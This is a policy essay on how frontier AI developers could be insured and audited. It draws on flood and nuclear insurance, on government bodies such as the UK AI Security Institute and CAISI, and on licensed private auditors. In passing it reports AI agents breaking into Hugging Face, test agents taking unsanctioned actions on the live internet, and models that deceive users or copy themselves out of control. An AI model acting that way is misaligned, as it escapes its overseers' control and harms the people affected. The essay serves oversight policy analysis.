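In federal flood insurance, private companies sell most of the policies and handle the claims, while the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sets the premiums and the government bears the losses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined six of these companies in 2009. Over three years, FEMA had paid them $327 million more than their actual expenses, about a sixth of its total payments to them. FEMA had not systematically considered their actual costs when setting the payments. A government that hires private firms to run AI insurance would need the right to examine their accounts and the staff to do it.

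The premiums have been too low as well. In 2021 FEMA began basing prices on each property's risk, but Congress limits how fast premiums can rise. The GAO estimated in 2023 that the median annual premium would have to rise from $689 to $1,288 to cover the risk, and that it would take until 2037 for about 95 percent of policies to reach full price. Congress cancelled $16 billion of the programme's debt in 2017, but the programme still owes the Treasury more than $20 billion. The private companies had little to do with this, because they don't set the prices. They also lose nothing when a badly placed house floods, so they have little reason to ask its owner to raise it above the flood level.

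The nuclear industry spreads losses more widely. Utilities didn't want to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers wouldn't offer it, so Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act in 1957. A pool of private insurers, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), covers about the first $500 million of claims from an accident. After that, all reactor operators must contribute, up to about $13 billion in total, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). The operators' liability ends there. Congress has promised to consider further compensation but hasn't committed a sum. Because operators would pay for one another's accidents, each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. They also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to the plants.

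ANI employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adds surcharges for the risks it finds. Trout reports that ANI's ratings correlate with the findings of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, whereas a report for the government had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents by the commission showed that the insurers' figure was closer. This is the best evidence that private insurers can price a rare disaster. However, a high estimate also justifies a high premium, and ANI had no competitor to undercut it.

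Nuclear insurers work alongside a public regulator that can shut down a plant, so it is hard to tell how much their own inspections add to safety. Even Trout, who admires the arrangement, doesn't claim in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that insurers could fully replace regulation.

| Insurance | Who bears the loss | Who sets the price | Who inspects and administers |
|---|---|---|---|
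| Early boiler insurance | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |
| Workers' compensation, exclusive state fund | State fund | State fund | State fund and other state inspectors |
| Federal flood insurance | Federal government | FEMA, within limits set by Congress | Private companies sell policies and handle claims |
| Nuclear liability | Private pool, then all reactor operators | Pool for the first layer, federal law for the second | Pool, alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission |

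### AI insurance in 2026

Most business insurance policies don't mention generative AI, and people in the industry generally interpret them as covering it. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that insurers are preparing to exclude it. Verisk, whose subsidiary writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed one for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and by April state regulators had reportedly approved over 80 percent of requests. In July, Verisk confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents too.

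Approval only allows an insurer to use an exclusion, and AIG says it has no current plans to use its own. The exclusions don't make AI safer in the way that boiler insurance made boilers safer. An owner whose boiler failed an inspection could repair it and get his cover back, but a business that loses its AI cover through a blanket exclusion doesn't learn how to regain it.

A few specialists offer conditional cover. AIUC has written a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and sells up to $50 million of insurance to each company whose products pass an audit against it. Its customers include ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Armilla offers up to $25 million for failures such as false statements by a chatbot. It acts as an agent for insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, so Armilla deals with the client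 while the insurers bear most of the loss. Flood insurance has the same weakness, although Armilla's insurers can stop backing it if claims get too high.

AIUC also has close links to the evaluators. Trout, Dattani and Kvist disclose in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that one of AIUC's founders sits on METR's board and another sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. If AIUC insured a developer that METR evaluates, a METR board member would have a financial interest in the result.

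The developers of frontier models are much harder to insure than the businesses that use them. OpenAI had reportedly obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks by October 2025, but Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. A captive would leave the developer inspecting itself, and CSIS objects that it does nothing to expand the wider insurance market.

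### Whether insurers would police frontier developers

Insurers inspect to avoid claims, so a developer nobody can sue has little need of insurance. Comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), published by the Institute for Law & AI, criticise the group's draft on AI policy for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause, and warn that insurance probably won't work without liability. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, relies mainly on reporting and caps penalties at $1 million even for a major disaster. A law that protected certified developers from lawsuits could further weaken insurers' reason to inspect them.

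A liability insurer saves money if its client causes less harm, but also if victims find the harm harder to prove. It might therefore advise a developer to keep fewer records, which would make an auditor's job harder. Trout thinks that strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was careful, would weaken this incentive. Under the more usual negligence rule, courts tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covered every frontier developer might then prefer industry standards to stay low.

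Insurers have traditional tests for whether they can cover a new risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) traces them to Baruch Berliner's 1982 work. The tests it lists include whether losses happen by chance, how large the worst loss could be, and how much the client knows that the insurer doesn't. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, judged in October 2025 that generative AI fails the last two.

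When a disaster could cause far more harm than a policy covers, the insurer can have even less reason than the developer to want precautions. Trout estimates that no company has more than about $20 billion of cover for property damage and liability. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has $50 billion in assets and a 1 percent chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $500 million. A $1 billion precaution that halved the chance of disaster would save society $2.5 billion a year, the developer $250 million, and an insurer with $2 billion at stake $10 million.

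Trout largely accepts that insurance wouldn't solve this problem for the biggest developers. His case for it depends more on the claim that founders' overconfidence and the race for customers encourage managers to ignore a remote disaster. A large premium is harder to ignore because it is due every year. This is plausible, but it only works if the premium falls when the developer becomes safer, and cyber insurers rarely offered one that did.

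An insurer normally relies on its clients having accidents at different times. If it covers 1,000 businesses that each have a 1 percent chance a year of a $10 million loss, it expects to pay $100 million a year. When the losses are independent, it will pay more than $200 million in well under 1 percent of years. But if the losses all come from one fault in an AI model the businesses share, it still pays $100 million a year on average, with a 1 percent chance each year of owing $10 billion. Inspecting the businesses won't help much, because the fault lies with the developer. The insurer would have to examine the model itself, which requires the developer's permission.

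Insurers have no record of catastrophic losses from frontier AI on which to base premiums. Suppose five frontier developers have each operated for four years without a catastrophe. At the 95 percent confidence level, those 20 developer-years are compatible with any annual risk per developer from zero to 14 percent, which is too wide a range for an insurer to set a sensible price. Nuclear insurers also had little loss history, but engineers could model how a reactor might fail, and a reactor's design stays much the same for decades. An AI developer, by contrast, may replace its main model within months.

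Insurers do worst with dangers they haven't considered. Before September 2001, US insurers included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Trout points out that governments and markets also failed to foresee the attacks, and he would require AI insurers to search systematically for new threats. Those searches could help a public audit body if the insurers shared what they found.

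Trout proposes making frontier developers buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. He would bar captives and accept only insurers with strong credit ratings. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects them to charge 6 to 10 percent of the amount insured each year for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars. At those rates, OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. He expects insurers to refuse to cover more than about $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual and, if they failed to, make the insurance industry create a pool like ANI.

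A mutual would have access to the developers' own engineers, and members would want to prevent accidents that they might have to pay for. But the US has roughly a hundred commercial reactors and only a handful of frontier developers. If five developers owned the mutual and one caused a $20 billion loss and went bankrupt, the other four would owe $5 billion each. Members would also be inspecting their direct competitors, and might all prefer to keep embarrassing findings private. A government that relied on such a mutual for audits would need the right to see its inspection reports.

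### The state as insurer of last resort

Some harms would exceed even a mutual's resources. Noema's *your ai breaks it you buy it* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to prevent an even higher death toll. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that suggest a risk of much larger ones. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that courts would have to guess how the smaller accidents relate to the larger risks, and that developers might see hiring good lawyers as a safer investment than preventing accidents.

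Trout proposes that the government cover these losses and charge developers in advance. Any developer that trained a model above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, based on the computing power used and the estimated risk of disaster. In the nuclear programme, the government based its fees on a reactor's power output, so a careful operator paid as much as a careless one with the same output.

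To estimate the risk, a government agency would survey experts, most of them independent but some from the developers. They would be paid according to a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. The main part of the score for an answer is:

ln(share who gave the answer ÷ share that respondents predicted)

If 30 percent of respondents put the annual risk of a disaster above 1 percent, and the average prediction was that 20 percent would, each of those respondents scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. The other 70 percent, against a prediction of 80 percent, each score ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. In theory, people who hold an opinion should expect others to underestimate how common it is, so an honest answer has the best expected score as long as most other people are honest too.

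Developers would still want to report low risks to reduce their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee, but the developer might then exaggerate the risks to raise its competitors' fees. The larger problem is that honest experts can all be wrong. The survey measures what people believe, and they can answer it without inspecting a model. It could help a public body set a price, but without audits the experts would have little evidence to base their answers on.

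The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add money under a formula that favours projects with many backers. A project's total funding would be the square of the sum of the square roots of the developers' contributions. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million.

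The scheme is still a proposal, and Trout acknowledges that both mechanisms need more testing. If a disaster destroyed the state, nobody would be left to pay a claim, so the fee would be a tax on risk.

Government coverage has its own moral hazard. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that such coverage may leave the public with the losses while developers keep the profits. Fees that matched the risk would address much of this problem, but experience with flood insurance suggests that Congress might keep them too low. Developers asking for low fees would also have more influence with Congress than most homeowners do.

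CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a more limited backstop, in which the government would pay only for catastrophic losses beyond what private insurers could absorb. It warns against copying the nuclear law too closely. After a reactor accident, it is clear which plant was responsible, but if a faulty model had given bad advice in thousands of hospitals, the government would need investigators with access to the developer's records before it could decide which claims to pay.

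## Running audits from a government body

A government could employ the investigators who would sort out claims after an AI disaster and have them audit developers beforehand, when they would be more useful. It would have to give them a legal right to see models and records, because a developer can otherwise refuse. It would need to hire enough specialists and pay them well enough that they do not leave for the companies they examine. They would need secure premises and computers, because thieves want the weights of unreleased models and some tests for weapons risks draw on classified information. They would also need protection from ministers who dislike their findings.

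The computing power an audit needs is easy to overlook. The METR researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI, the company under investigation, gave them the credits for free. Their main tool was therefore a model from the same family as the models that carried out the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A public body with its own budget could have paid for the computing and used another company's model.

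### The UK's AI Security Institute

*AI oversight*, an opinion piece in Mint, calls the AI Security Institute the world's best-funded agency for testing frontier models. The institute received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in The Straits Times, reports that ministers announced a further £120 million in October 2026, nearly two years' spending at the current rate.

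The institute said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff. That year it advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, about half of which was an allowance on top of the ordinary civil service salary. A frontier developer can pay several times as much, but the institute has hired people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some specialists evidently accept less money for work they care about, though a government can't count on them to stay.

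No British law requires developers to give the institute access, though most have done so so far. In May 2026 a minister told the Commons that the institute was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies, according to Westminster Brief. It tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026, and its tests have found a large number of vulnerabilities in developers' models, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But because the institute depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, it has the same reason as METR to stay on good terms with them.

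A government body can do some of its work without an invitation from the developer. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber skills similar to those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute had white-box access because anyone can download the two models' weights. A private auditor would have had to find someone to pay for the comparison.

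The institute has also had its own containment failure. In July 2026, the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, agents in the institute's test runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. A public tester can lose control of a model just as a developer can, and compulsory access would give it more models to test. A law that grants such access should therefore require the agency to report its own incidents and let an outsider investigate them.

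Because the institute is a directorate of a government department, ministers can redirect it without asking Parliament. In February 2025 they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to the statement in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*. In the summer of 2026 a new government under Andy Burnham decided to disband the department. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation would take 12 months, "an eternity in AI", Computer Weekly reports. The early signs are better than he feared, as the AI minister kept his brief and now attends Cabinet, and the institute's funding has gone up.

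Members of Parliament have had less success in questioning the institute. The Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that it had waited almost two months for a reply to its request for a meeting, and was then offered a date during a recess. After the Hugging Face attack, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee sent its questions to the minister in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). That is the normal route for a directorate, but it means Parliament may hear about the institute's work from the politician who controls it.

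### The US center

CAISI, the British institute's American counterpart, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación. Computing for 25 investigations like METR's would use up the whole budget. CNA's *Head of US AI safety agency resigns* reports that CAISI tests unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and also works with Microsoft and xAI. Its agreements with these companies are voluntary.

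CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns within days of his appointment, after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post story cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July after three months. An official indicated that his appointment had been interim from the start, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). The head of CAISI's parent institute has since done both jobs.

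Burns's removal would worry anyone recruiting for a government audit body. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that a credible government evaluator has to hire people who have worked for frontier developers, because hardly anyone else has the expertise. Barring Burns from decisions about Anthropic would have dealt with much of the conflict of interest and let CAISI keep its director.

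Officials have also repeatedly changed the center's name and purpose. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. No statute prevented these changes, because Congress has never formally authorised the center.

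In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models with leading American ones. By August 2026 it had stopped publishing its safety assessments, and members of Congress were asking why. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the center more money. Both could happen, and a better-funded center would do little for the public if its findings stayed secret.

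The White House can already use CAISI's testing to delay a release. In 2026 OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of government-approved partners for about two weeks, at the administration's request, while CAISI did more safety testing. A White House official later said the administration had neither required nor granted permission for the full release, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A company can't easily appeal an informal request. Outsiders also can't tell what tests the model had to pass, because the White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

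The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also put export controls on two of Anthropic's models. Lau and colleagues describe how Fall joined talks with the company in June about restoring access to them. An evaluator who takes part in such talks will find it harder to persuade anyone that the next test of that company's models is neutral.

The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 would establish CAISI in law and authorise $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Obernolte told a hearing in January that it was "unhealthy" for each administration to start a new agency, MeriTalk reports. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that Congress should make CAISI permanent but wanted it to concentrate on standards, so a permanent CAISI could still do little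 testing.

### The EU and New York

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position of these bodies. It is part of the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, request access to a model and its source code, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access can itself lead to a fine. If the office lacks the skills for an evaluation, the Commission can appoint outside experts to do it.

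A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, in place since June, can put pressure on the office to act. If a model presents a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, the panel can issue a "qualified alert", after which the Commission can investigate. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. Officials could still decide not to investigate, but they would have to explain why they had set aside the panel's formal warning.

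The membership rules may keep out some of the people the panel most needs. At least 80 percent of members must come from the EU or a few neighbouring countries, and no more than three from any one country, according to The Next Web. The panel can therefore have at most three Americans, although most frontier developers are American. The Commission has held its enforcement powers for only a few months, too short a time to show how willing it is to use them.

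New York's programme has nearly the opposite strengths. In November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul launched the first state-run testing programme in the US, at a Binghamton University research center. More than 80 scientists will contribute, using computers from Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state and private organisations. But the center can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

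From January 2027, the state's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The Act will give the scientists more to read, but no access to unreleased models. They may lose some of this material, because the Obernolte–Trahan draft would stop states from regulating the development of frontier models.

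| Body | Access | Resources | Who can redirect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | About £66 million a year, with £120 million more announced | Ministers |
| US CAISI | Voluntary | $10 million a year; $100 million proposed | White House and Commerce Department |
| EU AI Office | Legal powers since August 2026 | Own staff, appointed experts and a 60-member panel | European Commission |
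| New York center | Public disclosures only | More than 80 scientists and Empire AI's computers | State government |

A government that gave an audit body British levels of funding and legal powers like those in European law would have a much stronger body than any of these four. It would still have to protect the body from the government's own interference.

### The case for compulsory government review

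Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the US government to examine powerful models before the public can use them. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asked agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to their models for up to 30 days, but it ruled out compulsory licensing. Gottheimer objected in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that a purely voluntary scheme "lacks real teeth".

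His American AI Security Act, which he introduced in November with the Republican Mike Lawler, would send the models to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service. Developers would have to provide the model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release, and do so again after substantially modifying it. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

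Gottheimer accepts that outside organisations can help developers test models, but says they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He has a good point about clearances. A tester who doesn't know which steps in making a weapon are hard may not recognise a dangerous answer, and governments keep some of that knowledge secret.

The NSA is a less obvious choice for the rest of an audit. The bill directs it to test for dangerous abilities, so a developer could pass despite having poor internal controls or a model that deceives its users. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so it has its own use for models that find software flaws. Its secrecy would also make it hard for outsiders to judge how well it did the work.

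Khan makes a more general argument for government assessors. She starts from FedRAMP, a US scheme in which private assessors check cloud services that companies want to sell to the government. Such schemes make sense when there are too many assessments for officials to handle. She argues that with roughly five frontier developers, there are few enough assessments for the government to do them itself. This could be faster, because Congress would not have to wait for a new industry of certified assessors to develop. It could also be more independent, because the developer would not be paying its examiner.

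She calls this second-party assessment. The US government is also a customer, since it buys AI models for its own agencies. That might make it a demanding examiner, but it might also make it reluctant to publish faults in a product that its soldiers and civil servants already use.

The number of developers also understates the work, because each one releases several models and updates a year and uses others internally before release. Khan acknowledges this and thinks a mixture of public and private assessors would be reasonable as the volume grows. She also accepts that the US government lacks the model access, methods and specialists it would need, although it could acquire them. Her argument is therefore strongest as a warning to Congress not to assume that private assessors are the only option. The claim about speed has less support so far, since CAISI spent much of 2026 without a permanent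 director.

### When the agency runs out of time

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published in June 2026, would eventually require a CAISI evaluation before the release of the most capable models. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed the deadline, for example because it was short of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

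Khan concludes that such a requirement binds developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. A finished review could at least embarrass a company that ignored it and might help victims in court, but an unfinished one might produce nothing to publish. Gottheimer's bill gives a finished review more force, but it too lets the developer release the model if the government misses its deadline.

An invented example shows how much capacity matters. Suppose five developers each submit a model or major update every two months, at unpredictable times, and each review occupies one team for the full month the law allows. If every review could start at once, an average of a = 2.5 reviews would be under way at any time. When all n teams are busy, the next model misses its review. Telephone engineers use the same formula to work out how many calls a busy exchange will turn away:

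share missed = (aⁿ/n!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ/n!)

| Review teams | Models released without a finished review |
|---|---|
| 2 | 47% |
| 3 | 28% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 6 | 3% |

If a ten-person team costs $4 million a year, CAISI's current budget would pay for two teams, and nearly half the models would be released without review. Six teams would cost $24 million and be busy only about 40 percent of the time, which a budget office might mistake for waste. An agency that also audited developers' records and security would need many more people, and Stein and colleagues think a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of audit staff.

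A 30-day extension would help when several models happened to arrive together. It couldn't make up for too few teams, because two teams can finish only two reviews a month and would still miss at least a fifth of the models. Developers could also cause more misses by submitting models when they knew the agency was busy, or by handing over documents slowly as the deadline approached.

Khan suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a further, limited extension instead of automatic permission. Lawmakers could also have the agency pause the review period while a developer owes it information, as the FDA does when it reviews medical devices. Some senators want to go further and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That would make a finding of danger much harder to ignore. But an understaffed agency with that power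 would have to either delay safe models for months or approve some models without reviewing them properly.

Compulsory review also has to get past the president. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November 2026 elections, and thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them.

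### Which weaknesses a government can fix

More money and an exemption from the civil service pay scale would fix much of the problem. If the agency in the example had to triple its spending on each team to compete with developers, six teams would cost $72 million a year. That is within the $100 million proposed for CAISI but more than seven times its present budget. OpenAI's blueprint recommends hiring rules like those the Commerce Department used for its semiconductor programme, but Khan points out that these make hiring faster without closing the pay gap. The British allowance shows that a partial exemption can attract good people, though no government is likely to match the shares a successful developer can offer.

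Secondments can bring in specialists for a year or two when an agency can't hire them permanently. They work best when the specialist comes from a university, a national laboratory or another government. Someone on loan from a developer would be examining either her own employer or one of its few competitors, and would probably want to return to her old job. Khan recommends recusal rules and cooling-off periods, but the pool of available people is already small. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Academics often rely on companies for computing power.

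Pay and secondments will not speed up the purchase of computers. Khan describes classified computing for frontier models as a substantial procurement and security project in its own right. An agency can save time by sharing machines that the state already has, as New York plans to do with Empire AI. In the US, the Energy Department's laboratories already run classified supercomputers. Free credits from developers would arrive sooner than bought or shared machines, but an agency that relied on them would be as dependent as METR was in the Hugging Face investigation.

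Statutory independence is the best protection against a change of government. A statute can list the agency's duties, so that ministers can't drop one just by announcing it. It can also set a fixed term for the agency's head and require the agency to publish. Under such a law, CAISI could not simply have stopped publishing.

A statute protects the budget less well. If one authorised $100 million for CAISI, Congress would still have to vote the money each year. The PCAOB lost part of its budget even though it is funded by a levy. Fixed terms of office may not be secure in the US either. In 2025 the Supreme Court let the president dismiss members of two employment boards while they challenged their removal, although statute limited his power to dismiss them.

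None of these remedies removes a government's interest in its own AI companies, or in foreign ones it hopes to attract. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy pressed for lighter rules on general-purpose models in the AI Act, when France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha hoped to compete with American developers. In Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits for the government's biosecurity work, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. That is more than the extra £120 million for the institute that tests their models. The credits give the ministers who oversee the institute a reason to value the companies' goodwill, even though the credits don't go to the institute itself.

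Congress dealt with a similar conflict in nuclear power, where the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry. In 1974 Congress voted to split the commission, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over inspection. AI audits could likewise move out of the departments that promote AI companies. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and the British AI minister works partly in the business department. A minister who wanted a lenient audit would then have to ask another agency, whose staff could put the request on record.

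## Licensing private auditors under public supervision

A government that can't hire enough auditors can license private ones and supervise them. Supervising takes fewer people than auditing, but supervisors need much the same expertise because they have to recognise bad work.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark 2023, updated 2026) contains the best-known design. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works for Anthropic, which their scheme would regulate. They think existing AI rules have two gaps. First, legislators can demand that a model be safe or fair, but they can't say what that means in engineering terms. Canada's toy rules specify how fast a flame may travel along a doll's fabric, and few AI rules are that precise. Second, governments usually leave such details to private standards bodies, whose technical committees consist mostly of engineers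 from the companies that will use the standards, and nobody elected these engineers to decide how much risk the public should bear.

Hadfield and Clark's answer is a "regulatory market", which would work like this:

1. The government sets an outcome. It can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle.
2. Companies and nonprofits apply for licences as private regulators, and show that their methods will achieve the outcome.
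3. Every developer has to buy the services of a licensed regulator. It chooses which one, and it can switch.
4. The private regulator writes detailed requirements, monitors the developer and, where the government allows it, collects fines.
5. The government audits the private regulators. It can suspend a licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it.

Clark and Hadfield first proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They distinguished it from self-regulation because the government, not the industry, decides what regulation must achieve. Their private regulators would also do more than audit, since they would write rules and could punish violations. The IVOs in American bills assess and recommend, but can't fine anyone.

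Hadfield and Clark sketch how the scheme could reduce the risk that frontier models help someone make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which developers must hire a licensed testing company. A group of experts would grant a licence only if a company's tests warranted "high confidence" that a model doesn't help terrorists produce certain toxins. They would decide what counts as high confidence, and would probably raise that standard as methods improved.

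### When competition raises quality

In this scheme, private regulators compete on price and efficiency but not on quality, because the licence is supposed to hold them all to the same standard. If the government enforces the licence well, an auditor can undercut its competitors only by finding a cheaper way to do equally good work. Otherwise, doing less work is usually the cheapest option.

To enforce a licensing system, the government has to be able to tell good auditors from bad ones. Accident statistics might make this possible for self-driving cars, but catastrophes from frontier models are too rare to judge auditors by. Suppose a careful auditor and a careless auditor each have two clients. Each of the careful auditor's clients has a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe a year, and each of the careless auditor's clients has a 5 percent chance (these figures are invented). Over five years,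 the careless auditor's clients have a 60 percent chance of no catastrophe, and the careful auditor's clients have a 10 percent chance of at least one. A regulator who judged by results would probably miss the careless auditor and might punish the careful one.

The regulator has to judge the auditor's methods instead, as Hadfield and Clark's expert group would. This is also hard. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. A Chinese technical standard, for example, requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions. Anyone can check whether a model meets that target, but a model that does could still help an attacker who keeps rephrasing a request.

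The threat of losing the licence also has to outweigh what an auditor gains by skimping:

chance of detection × chance of revocation once detected × value of the licence > gain from skimping

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a licence is worth $30 million in future profits. Skimping for a year saves the auditor $2 million and carries a 20 percent chance of detection. Honest work is then more profitable only if the auditor expects the regulator to revoke the licence in more than a third of the cases it detects.

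Hadfield and Clark want developers to be able to switch auditors easily, because an auditor that can't lose a client has little reason to improve. But developers could then also leave an auditor for being strict, as New York motorists could leave a strict garage. Switching can still help the regulator, because a new auditor may find what the last one missed. Hadfield and Clark expect auditors to expose competitors who cheat, and auditors have the best opportunity to do so when they take over a competitor's client.

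The market also has to be large enough for auditors to compete. Hadfield and Clark admit that competition would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies developed a given kind of AI. Each auditor needs several clients and has to fear losing some of them to a competitor. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments could limit each auditor's market share. They also expect a global market to support more auditors, since one auditor could hold licences in many countries. For frontier AI, though, most of those countries would be licensing auditors for the same few developers.

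The small number of developers also removes one attraction of the scheme. Hadfield and Clark point out that a government could supervise five or ten private regulators instead of, say, 1,000 AI companies. With five frontier developers and three to five auditors, the government would supervise about as many organisations as before and would know less about the developers.

Finally, auditors need enough income to develop new methods. Hadfield and Clark favor a market mainly because they say it would attract private investment that government can't match. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the whole audit industry would take in $50 million, shared among several firms. That would support good auditors, but probably wouldn't persuade many investors to fund expensive research.

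### California and Illinois

California came close to adopting something like a regulatory market, then backed away. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the official summaries of each version of the bill. Under an early version, from 2025, the state attorney general would have designated private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models. Applicants would have had to explain how they would deal with dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulative persuasion and models that copy themselves out of the developer's control. A designated body could have withdrawn a certificate from a model that fell short.

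If a certified developer's model had injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. Victims already have to prove carelessness in an ordinary negligence case. The presumption would have mattered most to victims with little evidence, and they may lack it because the developer holds the records.

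Legal protection gives developers a reason to join a voluntary scheme, and Fathom still lists "legal clarity" among the benefits of joining one. But a lenient certificate protects a developer just as much as a strict one. Suppose a developer expects lawsuits to cost it $100 million a year, and a certificate would reduce this by $30 million. A strict auditor demands $50 million of safety work, which would save the developer a further $20 million in lawsuits, while a lenient auditor demands none. If both charge the same fee, the developer is $30 million better off with the lenient one. Without certificates, the developer would still have little reason to do the safety work, but it would at least pay for the harm it caused.

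A legislature could limit any protection to developers that don't choose their own auditor, or cancel it if the developer withheld evidence. California removed the presumption when it rewrote the bill. A later version would have created a state commission to set standards for auditors and decide which qualified as IVOs. It would have taken effect only if AB 1405, the bill creating the auditor register, also passed.

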